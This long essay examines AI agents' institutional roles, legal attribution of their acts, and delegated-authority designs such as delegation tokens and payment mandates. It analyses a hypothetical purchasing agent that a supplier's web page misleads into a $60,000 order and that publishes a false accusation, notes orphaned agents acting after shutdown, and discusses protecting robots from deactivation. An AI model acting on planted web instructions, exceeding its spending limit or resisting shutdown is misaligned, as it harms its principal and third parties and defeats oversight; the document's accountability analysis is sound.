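# Institutional roles for AI agents between tool and sovereign

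## What lies between a tool and a sovereign

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by acting in the world with little step-by-step human direction. A chatbot helps to draft an email, while an agent can receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

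A role is a set of powers, duties and resources that an institution attaches to a position, with rules for who supervises it and who can end it. The treasurer of a tennis club, for example, may sign cheques, must keep accounts, can use the club's bank balance, reports to a committee and loses the post if the members vote her out. Standing is an institution's recognition that an agent may do something that counts, such as sign, own, vote or be sued. A program can fill in an order form, but the order counts only if the seller, the bank and, in the last resort, a court treat it as an order.

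Agents with some standing of this kind have reached ordinary users. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts its user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, can also fill out forms and negotiate. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up in its first six weeks. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Lawmakers, firms and engineers now have to decide which roles such systems may hold and who is responsible when one does damage.

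### The two ends of the range

The tool is at one end of the range, and its acts are wholly its user's. A spreadsheet, for example, needs no permission of its own to add up a column. Tools are not necessarily safe, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay in favour of "Tool AI" (AI that people use and can control), acknowledges with the example of a chainsaw.

The sovereign, at the other end, pursues open-ended aims without needing anyone's approval. The word comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted advanced AI into tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a summary written for a reading group, defines these terms. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow one. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, in pursuit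 of objectives that may be long-range. Bostrom's "tool" is software that does not pursue goals, so his definition depends on how the program works. The definition given above, which depends on who counts as having acted, is more useful in law and management.

Bostrom had machines far more capable than people in mind, but the definitions don't require that. Grace remarks that an AI with an ordinary office job and no plans to take over the world would also be a sovereign. The line between genies and sovereigns is also thin. A command such as "keep the shelves stocked" has no natural end, so a genie that obeys it will behave much as a sovereign would until someone countermands it. Dots already fall between the two. In one example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match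 policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Unlike a genie, the Dot begins this errand without a command, but it still waits for consent, which a sovereign would not do.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) formally defines where the sovereign end of the range begins. It writes an agent's mandate at time *t* as *J*ₜ and counts the agent as autonomous when *J*ₜ = ∅, meaning that no principal retains authority over its behaviour. The definition does not depend on where the agent's goals came from, so an agent whose builder gives it a goal but keeps no say over it is autonomous from its first step. Nor does it depend on ownership or the power to switch the agent off, so an agent can be autonomous even if a company owns it and can cut its electricity.

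That last point matters because someone who has only an off switch can shut down an agent that buys inventory, but cannot tell it to buy fewer shoes.

### The parts of a role

Researchers often rank the systems between tool and sovereign on a scale of autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) begins with systems that can conduct a single automated task, moves up to those that can conduct a range of them, and ends at full autonomy, where the principal loses control. A law article, *The Law of Stop* (2026), starts with software that suggests a step and leaves the decision to a person. Its middle levels are systems that handle limited subtasks by themselves or return control when something unexpected happens, and its top level is systems that keep running unless a human overrides them. Such scales help in deciding how closely to watch an agent, but they are a poor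 guide to its standing, because an institution can set each part of a role separately: its powers, duties, resources, supervision and the way to end it.

OpenAI's Dot, an AI agent, illustrates the parts of a role well. It can act in more than 4,000 apps if the user connects them, but only the user can change a password (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Its resources are a cloud computer, its own browser and, in the United States, access to the user's money through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet. Supervision is fairly tight. The user still approves every purchase, and can watch and redirect work in progress on an activity screen (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). As for ending the role, the user can pause a Dot at any time (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*).

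Product announcements for AI agents are vague about duties. A human buying agent owes loyalty to the client and would normally have to disclose any money taken from sellers. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. It is much less clear who, if anyone, owes the Muse user the same loyalty.

A Dot has far wider powers than an agent that may only order stock for a shop, but the shop's agent is supervised far more loosely because it may order without asking. Neither can be said to have more standing, because range of powers and freedom from supervision are separate things. For the same reason, a request to give agents "more" or "less" standing is unclear. Grace reaches a similar result with two axes, one for how far a system acts on goals and one for how much say humans keep in what it does. The two tend to trade off, since a machine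 that people direct less has to direct itself more. But she also describes "autonomous tools", such as a program that reads scientific papers and writes popular books year after year, with hardly any supervision and without pursuing any wider outcome.

Property rights also come apart, as when a tenant farms a field that only the landlord can sell. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes that observation from the political scientists Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom and applies it to legal personhood, which it treats as a bundle that lawmakers can take apart.

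Proposals that tie the parts together can have odd results. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, sort robots and agents into three categories according to how deeply they are integrated into computing, the physical world, social life and reasoning. The middle category includes companion robots and AI tutors. Ning and Ding would give these machines limited rights, including protection against arbitrary deactivation, because people grow attached to them and losing one can cause measurable distress. Yet this protection would make the role harder to end without increasing the compensation an injured person could recover. Requiring manufacturers to give users fair warning would address much of the same worry without giving the machine a right against being switched off.

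### Oversight and accountability

Oversight means that a human can see what an agent does, understand it, and stop or correct it in time. A log provides no oversight if nobody can follow it or if it arrives too late to act on. Accountability means that someone must explain an act, can be sanctioned for it, and must repair the harm. Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had accountability without oversight on 1 August 2012. Its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and staff did not stop it in time. The firm was clearly accountable for the result. It lost more than $460 million, and the following year it paid $12 million to settle charges from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator.

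The reverse case would be a man who runs an agent from his bedroom under a false name. He reads every step, approves every post and can halt the program with one key. One of the posts ruins a local bakery. Although the agent was closely supervised, the baker can find only a username and so has nobody to sue.

Grace explains that oversight also takes people's time, since a machine that waits for consent needs a person available to give it. Checking in once a day takes little time, but a system would become very slow if a person had to understand its every internal decision, and closely supervised systems may then lose out to less supervised ones. A household that buys a few things a week can tolerate approving each purchase, but a wholesaler placing hundreds of orders a day will want to drop the approvals. Once it does, it matters a good deal whether someone is held responsible for the orders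 afterwards.

### Gaps, persons and debts

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in a 2004 article. People ordinarily hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could predict and control it. Matthias argued that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, nobody has enough control to be blamed fairly, because its maker cannot foresee what it will do and its operator did not write the rules it now follows. The argument is strong for blame but weaker for compensation. Employers pay for the negligence of their staff without having foreseen it, and a legislature could make the users of learning machines liable in the same way. That remedy requires a user, but Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay its own server bills and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is no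 person to hold responsible, however strict the rule.

A legal person is an entity that can hold legal rights and duties in its own name, such as a human or a company. Western legal systems divide the world into persons and things, and Ning and Ding observe that AI agents fit neither category well. A company has no body, but it can own a warehouse, sign a lease and lose a lawsuit, and its registration and official address give creditors somewhere to send their claims. Lawmakers can grant or refuse this status, and Idaho and Utah have passed statutes declaring that AI is not a legal person.

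Limited liability means that a company's owners do not have to pay its debts from their own property. An investor who puts $10,000 into a company that later owes $600,000 loses the $10,000 but keeps her house. The rule lets people finance ventures that they do not run themselves, and it moves part of the risk onto anyone the company owes. A bank can protect itself by charging more interest or demanding a guarantee, but a pedestrian hit by the company's van cannot. Legal personhood does not by itself bring limited liability. A Scottish partnership, for example, is a legal person, but its partners still owe its debts. Critics of personhood for AI worry about combining the two. Ning and Ding cite Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who warned of "responsibility laundering", in which people hide behind an artificial person that takes the blame. This protects them most when the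 artificial person has no money, a concern that also applies to companies run by an AI agent.

### Four tests and a purchasing case

Four tests apply to any role an agent might hold. A role passes on traceability if someone who sees only the act can find a person or organisation that must answer for it. It passes on supervision if a human can see and understand what the agent is doing and stop or correct it in time. Withdrawal requires that someone can end the role and cancel all the accounts, passwords and contracts the agent has acquired. Compensation requires that those harmed get paid, which depends on whose assets are available to pay them and how large those assets are.

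Supervision and withdrawal are easy to confuse. A person supervises a Dot by telling it to drop an errand, and withdraws it by permanently cutting off its access to the inbox and the wallet. *The Law of Stop* focuses on agents that humans oversee occasionally or not at all, because these are the hardest to stop. The bedroom operator's agent would meet the requirements for both supervision and withdrawal but fail the baker on traceability and compensation. Knight's software would meet the requirement for traceability but not for supervision.

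An invented case helps compare the roles. A shop lets an AI agent buy stock for up to $5,000 an order. A supplier's web page misleads the agent into placing a single order for $60,000 of goods that the shop cannot return. The agent also publishes a false accusation against a rival supplier, which costs that supplier $600,000 of business. The case leaves open whether the $5,000 limit was only in the agent's written instructions or also in the shop's payment system, because roles differ on this point.

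The two losses raise different problems. The $60,000 loss arose between a shop and a supplier that chose to deal with each other. The shop could have set tighter controls, and the supplier could have checked whether the agent had authority to spend so much. The rival supplier never dealt with the agent and had no chance to ask about its limits, yet its loss is ten times as large. If the agent is simply a tool, the shop itself placed the order and published the accusation, and is liable for both. If the agent is a sovereign with no property of its own, the rival supplier can prove every fact of its case and still collect nothing.

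## How the law attributes what software does

Attribution is the legal rule that treats an act of one entity as the act of another. It makes possible the role with the least legal status an AI agent can hold, in which the software is not a legal person but its orders and messages count as its user's. Courts developed the rules of attribution, known as agency law, for human representatives long before computers existed. In agency law, "agent" has an older meaning than it does in engineering. It refers to a person, such as an auctioneer or a sales clerk, who has agreed to act for someone else.

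### If the buyer were human

Suppose the shop in the purchasing case employs a human buyer, tells her to spend no more than $5,000 an order, and then finds that she has ordered $60,000 of goods.

Her actual authority covers whatever she reasonably believes the shop wants her to do, based on what it has told her and how it has behaved toward her. That includes an order for $4,000 but not the order for $60,000, because she knew the limit.

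The supplier may still rely on apparent authority. If the shop's own conduct gave the supplier good reason to believe that the buyer could place such an order, the shop has to honour it, whatever it told her in private. That conduct might be giving her the title of purchasing director or paying earlier invoices of the same size. The buyer's own assurances are not enough. A supplier who had never had an order above $3,000 from this shop would find it hard to show that the shop had given it good reason for the belief.

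The shop can also adopt the order afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The law then treats the order as if the buyer had had permission all along. The shop can ratify in words, or by putting the goods on its shelves once it knows what she did. If it does neither, and she had no authority of either kind, the supplier usually has a claim against the buyer herself, because someone who acts for another implicitly promises that she has permission.

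A separate rule covers harm to outsiders. An employer is liable for a tort (a civil wrong, such as negligence or defamation) that an employee commits in the course of her work, even if it hired, trained and supervised her with care. If the buyer had published the false accusation against the rival supplier as part of her job, the rival could sue the shop and would have to prove that she did something wrong, without having to prove any fault by the shop's owner.

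### Programs as instruments

Software falls outside these rules in the United States. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 digest of case law, which judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software never agrees to work under anyone's control. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement therefore classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user's legal position is the same as if any other instrument had broken down.

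Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes this as the apparent consensus, but adds that one could treat agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying the doctrine grows stronger as systems become more autonomous. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Anat Lior wants legislatures to amend agency law so that programs count as agents.

If the law treats a program as an instrument, the question of its authority does not arise. A shop cannot argue that its purchasing agent exceeded its instructions, just as it cannot argue this about a fax machine. This leaves the shop worse off against the supplier than if it had employed a human buyer, but better off against a rival supplier that sues over the agent's conduct. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and, as *Operational Agency* (2026) observes, AI is property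 that bears no duties, so it cannot breach one. The rival therefore has to prove that the shop itself was at fault. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who staffs a start-up with AI agents instead of people, and notes that it would be hard to hold the founder vicariously liable for what they do. If the staff were human, the start-up would have to pay for their torts.

Legislators in the 1990s had a narrower worry, that orders placed between computers might not be valid contracts. A contract traditionally requires two parties to agree, but when one company's computer reorders stock from another's, the people at both companies may not know there is anything to agree to. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute now in force in nearly every American state, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action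 or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Section 14 lets electronic agents form contracts with one another or with a person, even if no individual reviewed the terms. The term "agent" is misleading, because the drafters' comments describe the electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it.

Section 10 of the act also lets an individual undo a mistake she made while dealing with a program that gave her no chance to correct it. For example, a customer who typed 100 instead of 10 could use this rule. It does not apply to a shop whose own program makes a mistake, so the shop has to rely on ordinary contract law.

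The United Nations commission on trade law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for national legislatures to copy (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law is broader and includes systems whose output nobody can predict. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute what their systems do. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The action is still attributed to that person if they did not know about the particular step or expect the result.

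UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Attribution identifies the person behind an output, and other law determines what that person owes. Proving that the order was the shop's therefore does not prove that the shop must pay. Firms that trade with each other regularly can settle these questions in advance by contract, and Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

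### A chatbot, a hiring program and a shopping assistant

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and Air Canada refused the partial refund.

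In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

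The decision supports only limited conclusions. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. Air Canada never explained why it should escape liability and gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no serious defence to reject. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and it succeeded only because Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company with thorough test records might have been able to show that it had taken such care.

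In *Mobley v. Workday*, the "agent" is Workday, a company that sells software employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, alleging that the software had screened him out because of his race, age and disability. One of his rejections had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that it was not the employer, but Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that federal discrimination statutes also count an employer's agent as an employer. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that its customers had delegated to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In her July 2024 order, Judge Rita Lin distinguished this delegation from the use of software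 that applies an employer's criteria by rote.

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or older who choose to join, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute does not let applicants sue over a policy's unequal effects, but the court refused to dismiss the claim, HR Dive reports. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) dates Mobley's third amended complaint to 27 March 2026. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. If the theory survives, courts could hold both an employer and its software vendor liable for the same rejection.

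*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a user's permission lets an agent enter a site whose owner objects. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California statute.

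In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Her ruling extended to AI agents the principle that a site's owner can shut out a third party even if the site's users have let it in. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) calls this the *Power Ventures* principle, after an earlier case involving Facebook. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the user had. The opinion called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent.

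The ruling is a limited win for agents, because the court did not hold that a user's permission overrides the owner's objection. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and the judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's article, asks where this leaves Perplexity's users. If they are the ones who entered the site, Amazon could pursue them.

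The ruling also relied on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, according to a passage of the opinion in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). OpenAI's Dots have their own cloud computer, so a Dot's visit to a shop may come from OpenAI's computers rather than the user's, and a court could well decide that case differently. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software trade group supporting Amazon complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. The Ninth Circuit nonetheless refused a rehearing on 10 September. The case is now back in the district court, and Amazon has since amended its complaint, according to Everything-PR's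 *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026).

### Is existing law enough?

Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think that software needs no legal personhood and that the real task is to keep the companies behind it responsible. They are wary even of relying too heavily on agency law. They argue that the more independence lawmakers and judges attribute to a program, the more its maker will try to limit its own liability for what "the agent" did. Air Canada's defence was a clumsy attempt to limit its liability in this way.

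Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar conclusion by separating an entity's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. A court could treat a program's conduct as intentional under one particular rule, and attribute that conduct to a company, without making the program a legal person. Attribution would then achieve the practical results that advocates of AI personhood want.

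That proposal responds to a real weakness in the law. Criminal law, copyright and free speech law often make liability depend on intent, as Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Present AI agents have no intentions in the human sense, and their users may not have intended what the agents did either. A firm could therefore reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with a program. Ayres and Balkin would solve this with objective standards, such as reasonableness, which depend on conduct rather than state of mind, and would hold the people who design, deploy and use the program responsible when those standards are not met. Much of negligence law already works this way.

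Defamation shows why the choice of standard matters. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT gave a journalist a false summary of a lawsuit, which said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the summary, which weakened the claim, but the court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. OpenAI would have found it much harder to win on that last point under a standard that applied to the output itself.

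Kolt is more worried about what happens before anyone sues. People who hire others to act for them have always faced the problem that the person they hire knows more about the work. They manage it by checking up, tying pay to results, and threatening dismissal or a lawsuit. He doubts these methods will control AI agents, whose decisions can be too opaque to interpret and too fast to follow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that an AI system has no body to imprison and no feelings that punishment could affect. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt cites, thinks agency law stops being useful in the cases where speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

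The inability to punish software hardly matters for compensation, because the supplier can get the $60,000 it wants from the shop. Prevention is more difficult. If the shop has to pay for its agent's mistakes, it has a reason to buy a better agent or watch the one it has, but it can act on that reason only if it can tell a careful agent from a careless one. Otherwise, it can reduce the risk only by using agents less or limiting what they are technically able to do. I therefore hesitate to treat Kolt's objection as an argument for personhood, since giving the agent a legal status would not make its actions any easier to see.

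### Who pays for the $60,000 order

The model law attributes the order to the shop because the shop used the system for buying, even though the result surprised the shop. American law reaches the same conclusion by treating the program as the shop's tool. Even if the $5,000 limit was part of the payment system and the payment failed, the shop could still owe the price, because a contract can exist before anyone has paid.

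The shop may still be able to get out of the contract. Article 8 of the model law, which countries can leave out, bars the supplier from relying on the order if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the shop did not expect it. The shop has a good chance of meeting the second condition if the order is twelve times as large as any it has placed before. The first is harder to meet, because the more widely known it becomes that web pages can mislead AI agents, the more reasonable it is to expect a shop that uses one to foresee such an order.

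Ordinary contract law may serve the shop better, because it takes into account who caused the mistake. American courts generally let a buyer cancel a contract if the seller made a false statement about something important and the buyer justifiably relied on it, even if the seller made it innocently. Suppose the supplier's page asks for a quantity in bottles of olive oil, at $12.50 each, but its ordering system counts in cases of twelve. The agent enters 400, which should cost $5,000, and the shop gets an invoice for $60,000. A court would very likely release the shop, or find that it had bought only 400 bottles. *Moffatt* helps the shop here, because Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

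The shop has a weaker case if the page was accurate. For example, the agent might have read on a banner that many customers order 400 cases before Christmas and taken this as an instruction. The shop probably has to pay unless the supplier had reason to notice the mistake.

If the supplier's ordering system is also automatic, it is unclear whether the supplier had reason to notice. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining what the user of an automated system knows or intends, but left the matter to judges. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program had sold at about 250 times the market rate. The majority refused to treat the trades as void for mistake because the programmer had not set that price in order to exploit anyone's error. Looking at the programmer's knowledge makes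 sense when the programmer chose the program's responses in advance, but it helps little with a trained model whose developers never considered olive oil orders.

The shop also has to act promptly. If it discovers the error and sells the oil anyway, it will probably lose its right to cancel, much as an employer ratifies an unauthorised order by keeping the goods.

The rival supplier is in a weaker position. The accusation counts as the shop's statement, but American defamation law generally requires even a private plaintiff to prove negligence. If a human buyer had carelessly written it in the course of her work, the shop would be liable for her carelessness. Because a program wrote it, the rival has to show that the shop itself was careless in choosing the agent, setting it up or watching it, and the shop can reply that it bought a reputable product and had no warning. Under the approach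 of Ayres and Balkin, a court could compare the agent's conduct with that of a reasonable buyer, who would not publish such a charge without checking it. Even under present law, the rival should find out why a program for ordering stock was able to publish anything, since the answer might show that the shop set it up carelessly.

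## Delegated authority and its limits

Delegated authority is revocable permission to act for a principal within stated limits. For example, a shop might let its purchasing agent spend up to $5,000. Because the law treats the agent's orders as the shop's own, that limit protects the shop only if the agent obeys it or another system enforces it. People usually delegate authority in words, to a human who understands them. Engineers are trying to express it in a form that a bank's or supplier's computer can check before accepting an order.

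### What goes wrong with a shared password

The easiest way to let an agent act is to give it the account owner's password. The supplier's website cannot distinguish the agent from the owner, so the agent can do everything the owner can, including changing the delivery address or closing the account. Any limits exist only in the agent's written instructions, which the website never receives. To end the arrangement, the owner has to change the password, which also locks out every other program that uses it. In a dispute, the site's records show only that someone logged in as the owner.

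*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal gives the agent access to every patient record, including a video, which the text-only agent cannot process. The agent adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the available information, but the physician overlooks it, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. If the login had included the agent's limitations, the portal could have sent the video to a human.

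Many apps avoid password sharing by using a standard called OAuth. The user approves a connection once, and the app receives an access token that a website accepts in place of a password. A token can grant much narrower access than a password, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it. However, it usually covers what the app may do in general, and the user may want something different for a particular task. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. If the user approved purchases weeks ago, the token still works at the checkout, and the retailer cannot see the new instruction because it stays with the agent's provider.

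### Three tokens

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. The user signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. An ID token identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. A separate agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities. The user then signs a delegation token, which links the agent to the user by referring to both of these tokens. The delegation token can also contain the agent's limits, an expiry time and an address where websites can check whether the user has withdrawn it.

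When the shop's agent tries to place an order, the supplier's website checks the owner's signature and confirms with the identity provider that the two ID tokens are genuine. It then checks that the delegation token is still in force and compares the order with the limits. If the limit is $5,000 and the order is for $6,000, the website refuses it. The owner can cancel the delegation token without changing any password.

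Relying on an identity provider reduces privacy, because the provider can track which services each agent visits. South and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the user or agent presents signed credentials directly to the website, but less ready-made software exists for tasks such as withdrawing a permission.

### From plain language to access rules

An owner will probably describe the agent's limits in ordinary language, which software cannot enforce reliably. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as files, accounts and websites. They base their system on resource limits, because a computer can list the resources and check each request against the list.

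In one example, a user writes that an agent may read and change the "projectAlpha" directories but may not open financial folders. A language model turns this into formal rules that allow the project's directories and block a folder called "financials2023". The user reviews the rules, corrects them if necessary and approves them. Conventional software then enforces the rules, so they still apply if a web page misleads the agent.

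The weak point is translating the user's instructions into rules. If someone has saved the payroll in a projectAlpha folder called "misc", the model may leave it accessible and the user may not notice. South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can miss such errors, that rules go out of date as people add files, and that attackers could try to manipulate the model that writes the rules. A limit such as "no order above $5,000" is much easier to translate than "nothing confidential".

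### Chains of delegation

An agent may pass part of its work to a second agent, which may hire a third. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that authority can spread too far along such a chain, so that an agent with the job of summarising a document also gets permission to edit it. The usual remedy is to let an agent pass on only authority that it has itself. If *G*₁, *G*₂, … , *G*ₙ are the sets of acts that successive grants permit, the effective authority *E* of the last agent must satisfy

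*E* ⊆ *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ.

The agent may do only what every grant above it allows. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not entitle the agent to do everything within that limit at all later times. For example, a bank might suspend an agent's payments while it investigates a suspicious order.

Suppose a shop authorises a purchasing agent, which authorises an oil agent, which in turn authorises an auction agent to bid for stock.

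| Grant | Permitted purchases | Limit per order | Total limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop to purchasing agent | All food | $5,000 | $20,000 | 31 December |
| Purchasing agent to oil agent | Olive oil | $3,000 | $8,000 | 20 December |
| Oil agent to auction agent | Olive oil and freight | $4,000 | $6,000 | 15 January |
| **What the auction agent may do** | Olive oil | $3,000 | $6,000 | 20 December |

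The auction agent gets the lowest limit and the earliest date in each column. It cannot book freight, because neither of the grants above it covers freight. Some systems would refuse to issue the third grant. *AgentCap* (2026), for example, treats a request that would widen authority as malformed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) leaves the calculation to the surrounding infrastructure, so that an agent cannot raise its own limit.

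A limit on total spending needs an additional rule when an agent divides its budget among others. The purchasing agent, which has a $20,000 limit, could give $15,000 to the oil agent and another $15,000 to a pasta agent. Each amount is below the limit, but together the two agents could spend $30,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the budgets of all the agents under a parent add up to no more than the parent has left. The system must also update the balance in a single step, or two simultaneous orders could both rely on the same unspent money. *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving the money before the order goes through.

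If the shop cancels the first grant at noon on 10 December, all three agents should lose their authority at once. In AgentCap, the verifying software checks every link from the last agent back to the first grant, confirming that the signature is valid, that the authority has not grown and that nobody has withdrawn it. If any link fails, the whole chain is invalid. But if a system checks only at the start of a task, the auction agent might keep bidding all afternoon. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls agents that continue after someone has shut down their supervisor "orphaned instances", and recommends that a withdrawal interrupt work in progress.

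An agent that is offline cannot learn that its permission has been withdrawn. For risky powers, AOS recommends short-lived permissions and a live check before use. If the auction agent's permission must be renewed every 15 minutes, the agent can keep acting for at most 15 minutes after the shop cancels. Constant checking slows a system down, but according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the delay should be tolerable for AI agents because their tasks usually take longer than exchanges between conventional programs. Withdrawal does not undo a bid that the agent won at 11:59.

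Agent-ZTA describes the narrowing of authority as an established constraint, while *Authorization Architectures* calls it "a shared design intuition" among a few early sources on AI agents. The principle is old in computer security, but there is less agreement on how to apply it when the agents belong to different companies. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent restate its limits in its own system's terms, such as read-only access to two columns of an accounts table, and that the user or the first agent approve this version.

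### Payment mandates

Online checkouts generally assume that a person is there to press the buy button. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, says checkouts offer little support for delegated authority or for evidence of what an absent user wanted. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to fill this gap. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away. FIDO working groups are now turning the protocol into a standard, according to AP2's website.

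AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed permissions. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. An open mandate sets limits on a future purchase, while a closed mandate applies to one basket and amount.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for a purchase with no human present. The shop's agent first drafts two open mandates, for example to buy olive oil costing up to $5,000. The owner reads and approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that must not depend on a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows.

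The owner can now leave. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs a record of its contents and price. The agent then creates two closed mandates for that basket, one for checkout and one for payment, and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's record, a kind of digital fingerprint, so nobody can use them for a different basket. The supplier checks the checkout mandate against the owner's limits. The credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, does the same with the payment mandate. If either check fails, the purchase stops. Otherwise the agent receives receipts.

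In a dispute, these documents can show that the owner approved certain limits, that the holder of the agent's key agreed to this exact purchase, and that the purchase fell within the limits, but not that the owner would have wanted it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi et al., 2026) found that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent, because AP2 does not protect the web pages and messages that influence an agent's choice of product. If a misleading page leads the shop's agent to buy $4,800 of the wrong oil, the mandates could help the supplier, because they prove that the agent had authority to buy it.

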